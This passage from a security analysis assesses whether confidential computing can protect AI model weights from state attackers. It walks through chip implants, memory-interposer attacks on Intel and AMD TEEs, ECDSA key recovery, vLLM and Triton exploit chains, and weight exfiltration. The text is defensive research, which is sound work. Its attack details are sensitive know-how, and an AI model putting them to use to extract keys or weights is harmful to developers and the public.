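A laboratory can check a chip for alterations by grinding it down, photographing its layers with an electron microscope and comparing them with the design. In 2023 researchers in Germany, many of them at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, tried this on four chips, having arranged 40 differences between the chips and their design files. They found 37. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, made with a 28-nanometre process many generations older than the one used for Nvidia's Blackwell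 chips. The method also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million basic circuit blocks. At that rate, a chip with a billion blocks would produce more than 300,000 false alarms.

Grinding a chip down also destroys it, so the developer can inspect only chips that it will not install. If the foundry has put the same backdoor in every chip, any sample will contain it, but a sample can easily miss implants added to only a few. Suppose a developer owns 12,500 servers, ten of which contain implants, and inspects 125 at random. The chance that the sample includes an altered server is only about 10 per cent, and the inspectors might still not recognise the implant.

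Inspection also assumes that the original design has no backdoor. If someone put one in the design files, the chip and the files will match.

### Whether a state would take the risk

The risk of exposing an implant may deter states less than some argue, at least for equipment in transit. The NSA repeatedly intercepted shipments to install implants, and the public learned of this from a leak, not from a customer who had found one. A state may also be able to disguise its work, since a weak random-number generator or a debugging feature left switched on can look like an engineer's mistake.

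The reply is stronger for chips, because a backdoor in a chip design would reach every customer, including foreign governments and researchers who study chips, and any of them might find it. Discovery could ruin the vendor and would alert every other target. The state would also have to prepare the backdoor years before the chips went on sale, without knowing which model they would run. Such an operation still falls within the SL5 threat model.

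Buying servers in bulk protects AI developers less than some argue. An attacker cannot tell which server will end up holding valuable weights, but the market has so few large buyers that servers altered at random could still reach a developer. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. Suppose one developer buys a tenth of all servers of a certain type, and a state alters 20 at random. The chance that the developer gets at least one is about 88 per cent. The drawback for the state is that about 18 altered servers would go to other customers, any of whom might discover the alteration.

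Bulk purchase makes interception harder in one respect, because a rack of 72 GPUs weighs more than a tonne and an agent cannot open and repackage it as easily as a router. Replacement GPUs and network cards are much easier to intercept, and if they are addressed to a known data centre, an agent knows where they are going. A developer could reduce this risk by ordering spares with the original servers and storing them under guard.

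Geography also limits what a state can do. For China, the most damaging changes would generally be the hardest to make, because they require access to chip designers in the United States or to factories mainly in Taiwan and South Korea. Chinese intelligence might find it easier to reach a parts supplier, freight company or repair depot, but an implant added there would usually still have to get past the TEE's encryption. The United States has better access to the chip designers, but its legal powers over American developers may make tampering unnecessary.

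On present evidence, a state could plausibly take over the host by tampering with hardware before it is installed, but whether it could get inside the TEE this way is much less certain. A state that did compromise the chip itself could defeat confidential computing without the attack showing up in the attestation report, so a developer cannot dismiss the possibility just because it is difficult.

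### Tests that would narrow the uncertainty

The cheapest useful experiment would be to repeat the Eclypsium attack with confidential computing fully enabled. A testing team would take control of the BMC and the DPU and try to copy dummy weights. If the attack failed against several generations of hardware, developers would have more reason to trust encryption to contain an implant located outside the chip.

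A developer could also have a trusted team hide harmless implants in a few servers and spare parts before delivery, without telling its inspectors. The share of implants the inspectors found would be better evidence of how well the inspection programme works than any list of its procedures. To check for changes inside the chip, vendors could give an independent laboratory their design files and let it choose accelerators at random from customers' deliveries. A clean result would make it less likely that a backdoor had been added to every chip at the foundry, but it would not rule out changes to a few targeted chips or a backdoor in the design itself. If several laboratories confirmed that even one accelerator had been altered, that would show the attack is practical, though investigators might still struggle to show who was responsible.

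## What an attacker with physical access to the servers can extract

A state that could not tamper with a server before delivery may still gain access to it in the data centre, for example by recruiting a technician or pressuring the company that owns the building. Someone with that access can open the case and attach equipment. In the past few years, university researchers have used cheap equipment to steal secrets, mostly keys, from Intel and AMD servers in this way. A thief who wants an AI model still has to use a key to get a copy of the weights or find a way to read the weights from the hardware.

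### Why encrypted memory still leaks

Anyone who taps the wires between an Intel or AMD processor and its memory modules records only ciphertext from a TEE, but the encryption is deterministic. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence against physical attacks, explains that the cipher's output depends only on the key, the data and the memory address. As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

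Suppose a processor always encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 at a particular memory location as K, R, B and W. An attacker who can make the processor store known numbers there can record which letter stands for which number. If a protected program later stores secret numbers at that location and the attacker sees R, W, W, K on the memory wires, he can look up the letters and read 1, 3, 3, 0 without breaking the cipher or knowing the key. Even without that record, he could see that the second and third numbers were the same.

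Server memory encryption also does not protect against replay, in which an attacker puts back old ciphertext. For example, a memory location might hold 1 while a program allows debugging and 0 after the program forbids it. A device on the wires between the processor and memory can record the ciphertext for 1, wait for the change, and supply the old ciphertext the next time the processor reads that location. The processor decrypts it to 1 and cannot detect that the value is out of date.

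Intel once sold a TEE without these weaknesses, the version of SGX for personal computers. It changed the encryption with every write but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, too little for a large AI model. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *Poster: TEE.fail*, Intel moved to deterministic encryption on servers to raise that limit to a terabyte.

### TEE.fail

TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto et al., October 2025) was the first attack to use an interposer on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They attacked servers with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected too.

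The interposer monitors only one memory channel, and an Intel server needs at least 16 of them to run a TEE. The researchers therefore changed the host's operating system to send the data they wanted over that channel at a moment they could control. This means an attacker needs administrator control of the host as well as access to the hardware. That is a real obstacle for a technician working alone, but a state could pair the technician with hackers who have already taken over the host.

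On the Intel servers the researchers went after the PCK, the key that certifies a server's report-signing keys. A small Intel program signs with it using ECDSA, a common signature method. For every signature, ECDSA needs a new secret number, k, which the program must never reveal or use again. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which anyone may see. If z is a fingerprint of the signed message, n a fixed public number and d the secret key, the program calculates

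s = (z + rd)/k mod n

where "mod n" means that the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by n. Someone who learns k can rearrange the equation to find the key:

d = (sk − z)/r mod n

If n = 23, s = 5, k = 5, z = 4 and r = 3, then sk − z is 25 − 4 = 21, and dividing by 3 gives d = 7. Putting 7 back into the first equation gives (4 + 21)/5 = 5, which matches s. A real n has 78 digits, so nobody can find d by guessing, but the formula is just as easy to apply.

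The number k leaked through memory in the same way as the secret numbers in the toy example. Max He explains in *From WireTap to TEE.fail* that Intel's code works through k about five bits at a time and at each step handles one of only 33 possible values. The researchers recorded the ciphertext for every possible value and matched what they saw on the wires against this list. About 50 matches give the whole of k, so one signature was enough to recover the key. Intel's code was written to leak nothing through timing, but that does not help when the attacker can watch the memory.

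The researchers used the PCK to certify their own signing keys, which let them sign any report they wanted. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged TDX report that contained nonsensical measurements but still received the highest trust status, UpToDate, from Intel's verification. UpToDate means that the machine has all of Intel's security updates, so a customer who required full patching would have accepted the forgery. The same article puts the attack time at about 15 minutes.

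The team then tested the forged reports against software that uses NVIDIA's confidential computing. They chose dstack, a toolkit for running applications inside TDX, and two programs built on it, one of them a front end for a language model. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and both programs passed NVIDIA's checks while the GPU work ran without TEE protection. An AI developer that relied on the same checks would release its weights to a machine whose owner could copy them.

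The AMD result was narrower. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine, but they did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. TEE.fail is therefore weaker evidence that a thief could impersonate an AMD server than an Intel one. AMD's newest processors hide a protected virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor to stop software attacks that watch it for repeats, but this does not stop an interposer, which reads the ciphertext from the wires.

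### Other attacks on the hardware

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin had already extracted AMD's attestation keys by a different method in 2021. They briefly disturbed the power supply to the security processor inside AMD chips, which made the processor run their code. With the extracted keys, they could forge reports for any firmware version without returning to the machine. The weakness was in start-up code that AMD builds permanently into the chip.

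*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) describes an attack that uses about $10 of equipment and one-time physical access to a memory module to make two addresses lead to the same place in memory. An attacker who controls the host can then change protected data through the second address. The researchers used this to forge attestation reports on AMD servers. Intel's TDX and the server version of SGX already checked for such duplicate addresses at startup, as Wilke notes in his doctoral dissertation, and AMD added a check of its own.

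Battering RAM defeated that check in 2025 with an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts and creates the duplicate addresses afterwards. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, put the interposer's cost at under €50. WireTap, from the team behind TEE.fail, recorded traffic to the older DDR4 memory and recovered an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Target and result | Fix |
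|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch (2021) | Wires attached to the server's board | Inexpensive lab parts | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 3; chip keys | None for chips already sold |
| BadRAM (2024) | One visit to a memory module, then control of the host | About $10 | AMD SEV-SNP; forged reports | Check for duplicate addresses at start-up |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer on DDR4 memory and control of the host | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP; protected data | New hardware |
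| WireTap (2025) | Interposer on DDR4 memory and control of the host | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX; signing key | New hardware |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the host | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, attestation keys; AMD SEV-SNP, application keys | New hardware |

The low prices reflect how little special equipment or skill the attacks take, which matters even to a state that could afford far more. An intelligence service would have a hard time getting a $170,000 instrument and its best engineer into the building, but it could give a small device to a technician who already works there.

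Physical security does not always protect an attestation key either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then read the secret from which AMD derives the chip's attestation keys. On those processors, a remote hacker could obtain what the Berlin team obtained by attaching wires to the hardware.

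### Stealing a key and reading the weights

A stolen attestation key is short enough to write down, and it keeps working after the attacker has removed their equipment. The attacker still needs the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service.

Reading the weights from the processor's memory is much harder with a device that only records memory traffic. The attacker's list worked against the signing program because each step had only 33 possible values. The cipher encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, enough for eight weights of two bytes each. Even if each weight had only 1,000 possible values, a block would have 10²⁴, and the attacker would need a separate list for each address. Intel likewise describes the method as one for "low entropy data", meaning data with few likely values.

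Devices that alter traffic are more dangerous, because they can sometimes get the processor to decrypt the data. On the older Intel servers that Battering RAM attacked, all SGX programs share one memory key, so an attacker can feed a victim's ciphertext to his own program and read the result. Intel replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some of its Xeon chips can encrypt memory under several keys, which gives additional protection. TDX gives each protected virtual machine its own key, so another virtual machine that received the stolen ciphertext would decrypt it to nonsense. Intel says Battering RAM was specific to its third-generation Xeon platforms, which predate those developers pair with NVIDIA's current GPUs.

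In a separate test, TEE.fail extracted a private key from a program running in an SGX TEE without attacking the attestation system. The program belonged to Secret Network, the blockchain that WireTap had also attacked, and the key decrypted the master secret that all the network's machines share. An AI developer's inference code also holds a private key, which it uses to decrypt the message containing the key to the weights. If that code leaked its private key in a similar way, a thief could record the message and decrypt it. Strict lists of approved machines would not stop him, because the server requesting the key to the weights would be genuine. Nobody has published this attack on an inference server, and programmers could make it harder by choosing code that avoids writing to memory any values that could reveal the private key.

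The other place an attacker could look for the weights is GPU memory, which holds them unencrypted. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that the weights are loaded when the service starts and stay there unchanged while the GPU answers what may be millions of requests. An attacker who could connect a probe to that memory would therefore have a long time to read the weights and would not need to break any encryption.

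Connecting the probe is the difficult part. A server's ordinary memory plugs into slots, where an interposer fits easily, but a data-centre GPU's memory is sealed in the same package as the processor and joined to it by thousands of microscopic wires. Jain and colleagues argue that hardware probing could recover weights from GPU memory even with confidential computing enabled, but the attacks they cite use the PCIe link or the driver software. One of those attacks, Hermes, reconstructed a complete neural network from recorded PCIe traffic, which confidential computing would encrypt. No physical theft of weights from a protected GPU's memory is publicly known. A thief would also have to probe several GPUs, since a model with a trillion one-byte weights needs at least six GPUs with 180 gigabytes of memory each.

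A state could spend years in its own laboratory learning to read data from GPU memory, using GPUs bought on the open market. It would then have to repeat the work on a GPU that was holding the weights, and keep the power on throughout, because the memory loses its contents without power. Reading the weights from memory is therefore much less certain to succeed than stealing keys.

CloakLM is a partial defence. It slows suspicious copying over PCIe, shuffles the weights within and between the model's layers, and scatters them across the GPU's memory, so that a raw copy comes out jumbled. Jain and colleagues aim to make theft harder, but do not promise secrecy. The jumbled copy still contains the true weights, and a state with plenty of computing power could try to put them back in order. An attacker who controls the serving machine's operating system can read the map of where the weights are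 stored, so CloakLM gives no protection against them.

Encrypting GPU memory would be a more thorough defense. Jain and colleagues say it would slow the GPU prohibitively, since the GPU rereads the weights at every step of generating an answer. *SoK*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, surveyed 51 designs for TEEs on GPUs and other accelerators and found that many had no memory encryption and could not resist physical attack. In the designs that do encrypt memory, it attributes much of the slowdown to methods carried over from CPUs, which handle data in pieces of a different size. Encryption designed for accelerators might therefore slow the GPU less than Jain and colleagues expect.

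### The vendors' reply

After TEE.fail, Intel and AMD continued to exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Intel told the researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption with a microcode update. Every server already sold will keep the weakness until its owner replaces it.

The vendors' decision to exclude physical attacks is reasonable for the setting they designed for. A cloud company that owns the building can keep strangers away from the memory slots, and encryption that changed with every write would have covered far less memory. Chuang and colleagues accept that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, but they object that many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. For those customers, the exclusion removes the protection they wanted. An AI developer is in this position if it rents servers from a company that a foreign intelligence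 service might have penetrated.

### Guards, proof of location and tamper response

The defenders first reply that an attacker has to get into the data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works for a blockchain company that uses TEEs, describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. The author calls an interposer attack "loud" because several people have to bring in the equipment, fit it to a server and retrieve the results, and any of them might talk. The attackers also have to shut down an ordinary server before fitting a device under a memory module, which takes the machine out of service for a while.

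An outage is poor evidence of an attack, because GPUs fail often and technicians routinely open servers to repair them. Guards check a technician's identity and perhaps what he carries, but they are unlikely to recognise an interposer that a supplier has already built into a spare memory module. According to He, the researchers had to slow the memory so that their old instruments could keep up, which slowed the whole server. A developer could watch for that slowdown, but a state could avoid it by buying faster instruments.

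Proof of location is meant to show whether an attestation report comes from a server in a guarded building or one in someone's workshop. Intel has published a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre's operator signs a statement that it controls the server with a particular identifier. A key service would check this statement together with the attestation report. When *Physical integrity* appeared, Intel had not yet released the tools for the scheme, and AMD had announced nothing similar. Microsoft's cloud already adds its own signature to attestation, while Google's standard protected virtual machines did not at the time. The Proof of Cloud alliance sends people to confirm that a provider controls a given machine, which takes too much labour to do for large numbers of servers.

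Proof-of-location schemes work well against a stranger who buys a server, extracts its key at home and pretends to be part of a cloud. They do much less against theft inside the data center, because the operator's statement covers a server's identifier, and a key copied from that server carries the same identifier wherever the thief uses it. Resetting the server gives it a new identifier and invalidates the old statement, but someone must first suspect that the key was copied. A developer that keeps a strict list of its own machines gains little from proof of location, because the list already excludes strangers' machines.

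Tamper response means that the hardware reacts when someone opens it. Hardware security modules have done this for decades, and some wrap their circuits in a fine wire mesh and erase their keys if anything breaks it. Servers are harder to protect this way. Erasing the weights when the case opens doesn't help if the attacker has already switched the machine off, because losing power erases them anyway. He can then install his device, restart the server and wait for it to load the model again. The sensor would have to destroy something the server needs to rejoin the service, such as a credential that the key service requires, and the developer's staff would have to inspect the machine before issuing a new credential. Repairs would take longer, and attackers would have a reason to bribe the technicians who carry out the inspections.

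### Three kinds of site

All three defences work best on a site that the developer owns. The developer chooses the guards and technicians, can require two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server, and can film the work. It can also remove a server from the list of approved machines as soon as the case opens, then reset its keys after an inspection. An outsider with an interposer has little chance there. A state's best option is to recruit two people on the same shift, or one who can alter the records and cameras. That is difficult but within the means of an intelligence service that treats the theft as a top priority, and the chips would not stop the people it recruited.

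In a rented data hall, the developer owns the servers but another company owns the building. The developer can lock its cage, install cameras and send its own staff to do repairs. The landlord still controls the outer doors, the power and the guards, and other tenants' employees walk the same corridors. Much depends on whether the contract lets the landlord's technicians touch the machines. If it does, people the developer did not vet have access to them. Tamper response is more useful here than on the developer's own site, because it alerts someone outside the building when a case is opened. Proof of location adds little, since the developer already knows where its servers are.

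If the developer also rents the servers from a large cloud company, the provider's guards may be better than the developer's own. Proof of location is useful in this case, because the developer cannot record each chip on delivery and depends on the provider to say which machines belong to the provider. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing until 2025, sees the technology as a way to make it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data. In her view, no sensible company would order its staff to steal from a customer, because a single whistleblower could destroy the business. Her argument is persuasive about the company's management but does not cover an employee who secretly works for a state.

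When servers are abroad, several defences can fail at once if the host government wants the weights. It may be able to order the operator to admit its engineers and keep the visit secret. The guards would then let the engineers work undisturbed, and proof of location would not help, because the server would still be where it should be, in a building that the government controls. The engineers would have all the time they need and could take a server to a laboratory. *Physical integrity* makes a similar argument about the United States, citing the more than 11,000 national security letters (secret demands for records) issued in 2023. The example is weak because American law limits these letters to certain customer records, so the government cannot use them to tap a server's memory. The argument is stronger for countries where the security services face fewer legal limits.

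A developer with servers in such a country should assume that the local state can extract the servers' attestation keys. The developer can limit the damage by cutting a site off as soon as a server stops responding without explanation, and by never sending its most valuable weights there. Sensors help only if they work without the operator's cooperation and the developer can check them from its own country.

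The number of sites matters as well as their quality. Training usually takes place in a few closely managed clusters, but Jain and colleagues note that developers spread inference over many data centres, often owned by other companies, and each holds a full copy of the weights. If a developer served its model from 12 sites and each had a 2 per cent chance of a successful physical theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 22 per cent. Halving the number of sites would reduce it to about 11 per cent without any change to the chips.

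### Measuring the physical risk

A laboratory can easily test whether a chip's memory encryption is deterministic by writing the same value to the same address twice and comparing the ciphertexts. If Intel or AMD released a server processor that produced a different ciphertext each time and rejected old ciphertext, attacks that depend on repeated ciphertext or replay would stop working against it. Independent laboratories could confirm this within weeks of the processor's release.

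The danger to GPU memory is harder to judge because the only public evidence is an argument about how the hardware works. NVIDIA could resolve much of the uncertainty by paying a specialist chip laboratory to attack a GPU with confidential computing turned on and dummy weights in its memory, and by publishing how much the laboratory recovered, how long it took, and whether the GPU kept running. If the laboratory failed, a state with better tools might still succeed, but the result would put a lower limit on the effort required.

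To test the physical security of its buildings, a developer could hire a team to act as a technician recruited by an attacker. The team would have an ordinary repair visit, a harmless device the size of an interposer, and help from colleagues who already controlled the host. It would succeed if it left the device in a working server that then received the key to dummy weights. Running the exercise at each type of site, without warning the guards or the staff who monitor the logs, would show how far the defenders' confidence in guarded buildings is justified.

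## Whether the inference code that holds the decrypted weights can be exploited

A state needs unauthorized access to steal a vendor's key, alter a shipment or plant an interposer. Inference code is easier to reach, because a developer that sells access to a model has to accept requests from strangers. The code handles those requests inside the TEE, where it also has access to the decrypted weights.

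Attestation does not help if the inference code has a flaw. The hardware measures the program as it loads, and a flawed program still matches the fingerprint the developer approved. A typical attack later changes data in the running program's memory, which that measurement does not cover.

### From a hostile request to the weights

An attack can begin in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes two weaknesses in the program that an attacker can combine.

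The attacker first sends vLLM an invalid image. The library that reads images raises an error, and vLLM returns the error message, which contains a memory address. Operating systems normally place a program's data at random addresses so that an attacker cannot tell where it is. The leaked address cuts the possibilities from four billion to about eight.

The attacker then exploits a bug in software that decodes JPEG 2000 images. The decoder sets aside a block of memory for the picture, but a malformed file makes it write past the end of the block. If the extra data overwrites an address that the program later jumps to, the program starts running the attacker's instructions.

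According to Orca Security, a cloud-security company, an attacker can exploit the vLLM flaw with a link to a malicious video and needs no login. The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixes it. When Orca wrote about the flaw's disclosure in February 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed an attack using it.

Running vLLM inside a TEE would not block either step. The processor decrypts memory for any software in the protected virtual machine, including the attacker's. The weights are in the GPU's memory, but the virtual machine controls the GPU, so code with enough privileges in the virtual machine can copy them back into its own memory.

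The attacker then has to get the model out. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs only four bits of each weight, which comes to 500 gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights. A server that can send ten gigabits a second could transmit that in under seven minutes. If the attacker disguises the data as ordinary answers and sends one megabit a second, the theft takes about 46 days. Limits on outgoing data can make it take much longer.

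A thief who already has the encrypted weights only needs to get the decryption key out of the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker can reach the storage where the encrypted file is kept. The key is typically 256 bits (32 bytes), which is too small for any practical limit on traffic to stop.

The inference code can erase the key after decrypting the weights, but an intruder inside the TEE may be able to ask for it again by requesting a new attestation report that contains the intruder's own public key. The report is genuine, because the approved program did start on that machine. To defend against this, a developer can make the key service refuse requests except at planned restarts. On Intel's TDX, the inference code can also add an entry to a measurement register once it has the key. The entry remains until the virtual machine restarts, so reports requested before then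 no longer match the approved list.

### Flaws in widely used inference software

NVIDIA's open-source inference server, Triton, had a comparable weakness in 2025, which the security company Wiz describes in *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*. Triton's Python component exchanges data with a separate process through a shared memory region with a secret name. An oversized request produced an error message that revealed the name. Triton also lets users specify a memory region for their inputs and outputs, and it did not check whether the region belonged to them. An attacker who supplied the leaked name could read and change Triton's private memory through ordinary requests.

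From there, according to Wiz, an attacker with no login could take over the server and steal its models. Wiz withheld the last steps of the attack. It reported the problem on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published a fix 81 days later.

Researchers have found many other flaws in the same two programs. An engineer at the security company Trail of Bits found two in how Triton handles web requests that arrive in pieces (Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025)). These flaws let a remote attacker crash the service, and the engineer thought such bugs could realistically lead to code execution. Another Triton flaw came from the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Combined with other flaws, it let an attacker without a login run code with full administrator rights (Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution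 Vulnerability* (2025)).

Some vLLM flaws have come back after a fix. Model files can include Python code, and users can tell vLLM not to run it. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* describes versions that ran the code anyway at start-up, before any request arrived. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* reports that after the fix, two files for particular models still ignored the setting. A different flaw allowed malformed numerical inputs to crash vLLM and possibly corrupt its memory. The first fix only switched the affected feature off by default, according to the security tracker of NixOS, a version of Linux.

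| Flaw | Software | CVSS severity | What the attacker does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23319, with two related flaws | Triton | 8.1 | Sends requests without a login | Control of the server |
| CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311 | Triton | 9.8 each | Sends requests in pieces | Crash, perhaps code execution |
| CVE-2026-22778 | vLLM | 9.8 | Sends a malformed image or video link | Code execution |
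| CVE-2026-4944 | vLLM | 8.8 | Puts code in a model's files | Code execution when the model loads |
| CVE-2026-48746 | vLLM | 9.1 | Alters a web request's header | Use of the model without a login |

The severity score of 8.1 for Triton comes from *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), a record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. SecurityWeek lists one of the two related flaws as high severity and the other as medium. A developer that rushed to fix only critical flaws, those scoring 9 or more, would have left all three flaws in the chain unpatched.

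This is strong evidence that attackers can take over inference servers, but weaker evidence that they can steal a leading developer's weights, because the researchers studied public software on ordinary machines. A leading developer may write much of its own serving code and put other servers in front of it to check requests. But it may still use the same image decoders and numerical libraries, and a state has far more time to look for flaws than a newly hired engineer. No theft of weights from a TEE through its inference code is publicly known.

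### Attacks from a hostile host

An intruder who controls the host can bypass the public interface, because the host delivers the protected virtual machine's network traffic and signals it when a device needs attention.

Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in two 2024 papers that those signals can be exploited. The first attack, Heckler, worked on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The hypervisor sent the protected machine an interrupt that old 32-bit programs used to request a service from the operating system. The operating system treated it as a real request and wrote its reply to a processor register, overwriting a value the interrupted program was keeping there. The researchers sent the interrupt just as a login program was about to reject a password, which made the program accept it.

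The other attack, WeSee, worked on AMD processors. When a protected virtual machine needs the hypervisor's help, a special exception can make its operating system copy selected data to or from the hypervisor. The researchers sent false exceptions to control what the operating system copied. They extracted the keys that protected a web server's connections and opened a command line with full administrator rights. An intruder with this access to an inference server could look for the weights or the key that decrypts them.

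Linux developers changed the operating system to block both attacks. Neither attack broke the memory encryption or changed the measured program, so a vulnerable machine would still have passed attestation unless its owner had removed the old version from the approved list.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks to a confidential inference system into systemic and introduced. Systemic risks come from flaws in the system's components, such as the processor's isolation or the driver that requests attestation reports. A flaw in an accelerator might let an intruder load a program that reads protected memory from within. Developers can install patches promptly, and RAND also wants those at SL5 to employ experts who search for unknown flaws in these components.

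Introduced risks arise when the developer builds or configures the system badly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that software inside the TEE often acts as a client, for example when it looks up an internet address or contacts the key service. An intruder on the host can impersonate the server and send malformed replies. If the client fails to check certificates, the intruder can also intercept its connection to the key service. The developer might also leave a debugging mode on, forget to enable the accelerator's memory protection, or let the TEE contact more outside services than it needs.

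The size of the weights also creates room for encryption errors. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that encrypting too much data under one key can exceed a cipher's safe limits. AES-GCM, a standard choice, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so a terabyte needs at least 15 operations. Each operation under the same key must use a different starting number, called a nonce. If two share a nonce, anyone with both ciphertexts can combine them to cancel out the encryption and see how the two pieces of the model differ.

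Pattern Labs and Anthropic list possible failures, not incidents, and do not estimate how likely each one is. A careful developer can avoid most of the configuration mistakes but has much less control over flaws in an operating system with tens of millions of lines of code.

### Poisoned dependencies and build systems

A state can also put a flaw into the inference code before the developer approves it. The measurement on the approved list then matches the sabotaged program, so a server running it passes attestation.

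The SolarWinds intruders planted malware on the company's build server, where it replaced a source file each time the software was compiled, so engineers who read the stored source code saw nothing wrong. Reproducible builds should catch this kind of tampering.

Comparing independent builds of a program does not reveal a backdoor in a library they all use. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library used by many versions of Linux, after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer. Many researchers suspect a state was responsible, though nobody has proved it. If two companies had built the same program with the compromised release, their copies would have matched and both would have contained the backdoor.

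For five days in December 2022, people who installed the test version of PyTorch, an AI software library, could receive a malicious package with the same name as one of its components. The package sent files, including login keys, to whoever had uploaded it. A developer that kept its own vetted copies of each component would have been safe.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also worry about the tools used to build the protected program. They cite a 2016 demonstration in which a build process for Intel's SGX downloaded utilities over an unencrypted connection, so anyone controlling the network could have altered them. They recommend starting from an empty system image and adding only the libraries the program needs. RAND asks SL4 developers to use software that meets level 3 of SLSA, a standard for documenting how software was built. It cautions that the standard does not rule out malicious source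 code and that developers must check every dependency separately.

Sabotaged inference code could leak the 32-byte key in a way that is very hard to notice. Each side of an encrypted web connection normally begins by sending a 32-byte random number unencrypted. A backdoor could send a disguised copy of the key instead, and only someone who knew how it was disguised could tell it from a random number. Watching for large transfers is therefore a poor defence against a build-system compromise when the thief already has the encrypted weights.

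### Harmless operations that add up to theft

Even code without bugs can expose the weights if it offers the wrong functions. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight given its position in the model. A program that called this function a million times a second would copy a model with a trillion weights in under 12 days.

The vulnerability in RAND's other example is harder to spot. A researcher might reasonably want to run the model with his own loss function, the formula that scores how wrong a model's answers are during training, and see the score. If the system accepts any formula, he can write one that returns the first weight as the score, then another that returns the second.

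The same thing can happen with the basic arithmetic of a neural network. Suppose a layer's weights form this small grid, and the accelerator will multiply it by any input and return the result:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 2 |

For the input (1, 0), the first result is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 and the second is 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 4, which gives the first column of weights. The input (0, 1) gives the second column. Reading a grid with 16,000 columns this way takes 16,000 such multiplications. Inference requires both multiplying and returning a result, but in normal use the result passes through many more layers before anyone outside sees it. A composition attack rearranges permitted operations so that they output the raw result.

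On current NVIDIA systems, the protected virtual machine sends the GPU its operations. An attacker who can rearrange them has already broken into that machine and can copy the weights. Composition attacks matter more for the accelerators Thiergart and colleagues want, which would protect themselves without relying on the main processor, because an untrusted host could then be sending the accelerator its instructions. The SL5 draft therefore requires developers to ensure that a compromised host cannot exploit approved workloads, and suggests two ways to do it.

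One defense is to have the accelerator check the whole sequence of operations before it decrypts anything. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, built this into the firmware of the Huawei Ascend 910A, an AI accelerator. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the small programs that perform each operation, then computes an authentication code over those programs in their correct order. The host loads everything and queues the operations. When the host signals the accelerator to start, the accelerator first cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory. It then checks the queued operations, the programs and their order against the authentication codes, and decrypts the weights only if they match. It encrypts the answer before the host regains access to that memory.

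With a realistic input of 2,000 tokens, the checks slowed inference by only 0.91 per cent on a model with 125 million weights and 0.028 per cent on one with eight billion. With a 50-token input, they slowed the smaller model by 16 per cent, because their fixed overhead was large compared with such a short calculation. The smaller model also took 50 to 71 per cent longer to load, though loading happens only once per session.

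Dhar and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion weights and processed one request at a time. A commercial service spreads a much larger model over many accelerators and constantly regroups users' requests to keep the accelerators busy. The correct sequence of operations may therefore keep changing, and the owner would have to approve rules for valid sequences instead of a fixed list. Checking the sequence also does not reveal a bug within an operation. Dhar and colleagues leave side channels out of scope, and their security analysis is informal.

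The other remedy is to give the host fewer kernels to rearrange. Kernels are programs that perform operations on an accelerator, and engineers can fuse several into one so that the intermediate results never become available outside it. The developer then has to verify that no fused kernel leaks data, alone or in combination with the others. Three fused kernels can be run in 243 possible sequences of five, compared with more than 300 million for 50 separate kernels. A developer can examine 243 sequences one by one, although a thorough check must also cover longer sequences and hostile inputs.

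Fused kernels do not require the chip vendor's help, but Thiergart and colleagues say developers may find them harder to build. They say it is an open question whether either remedy is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research. Ordinary inference looks easiest because it repeats much the same calculation. Interpretability researchers need to examine the model's internals, and the remedies remove that kind of access.

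### How AI bug-finding changes the balance

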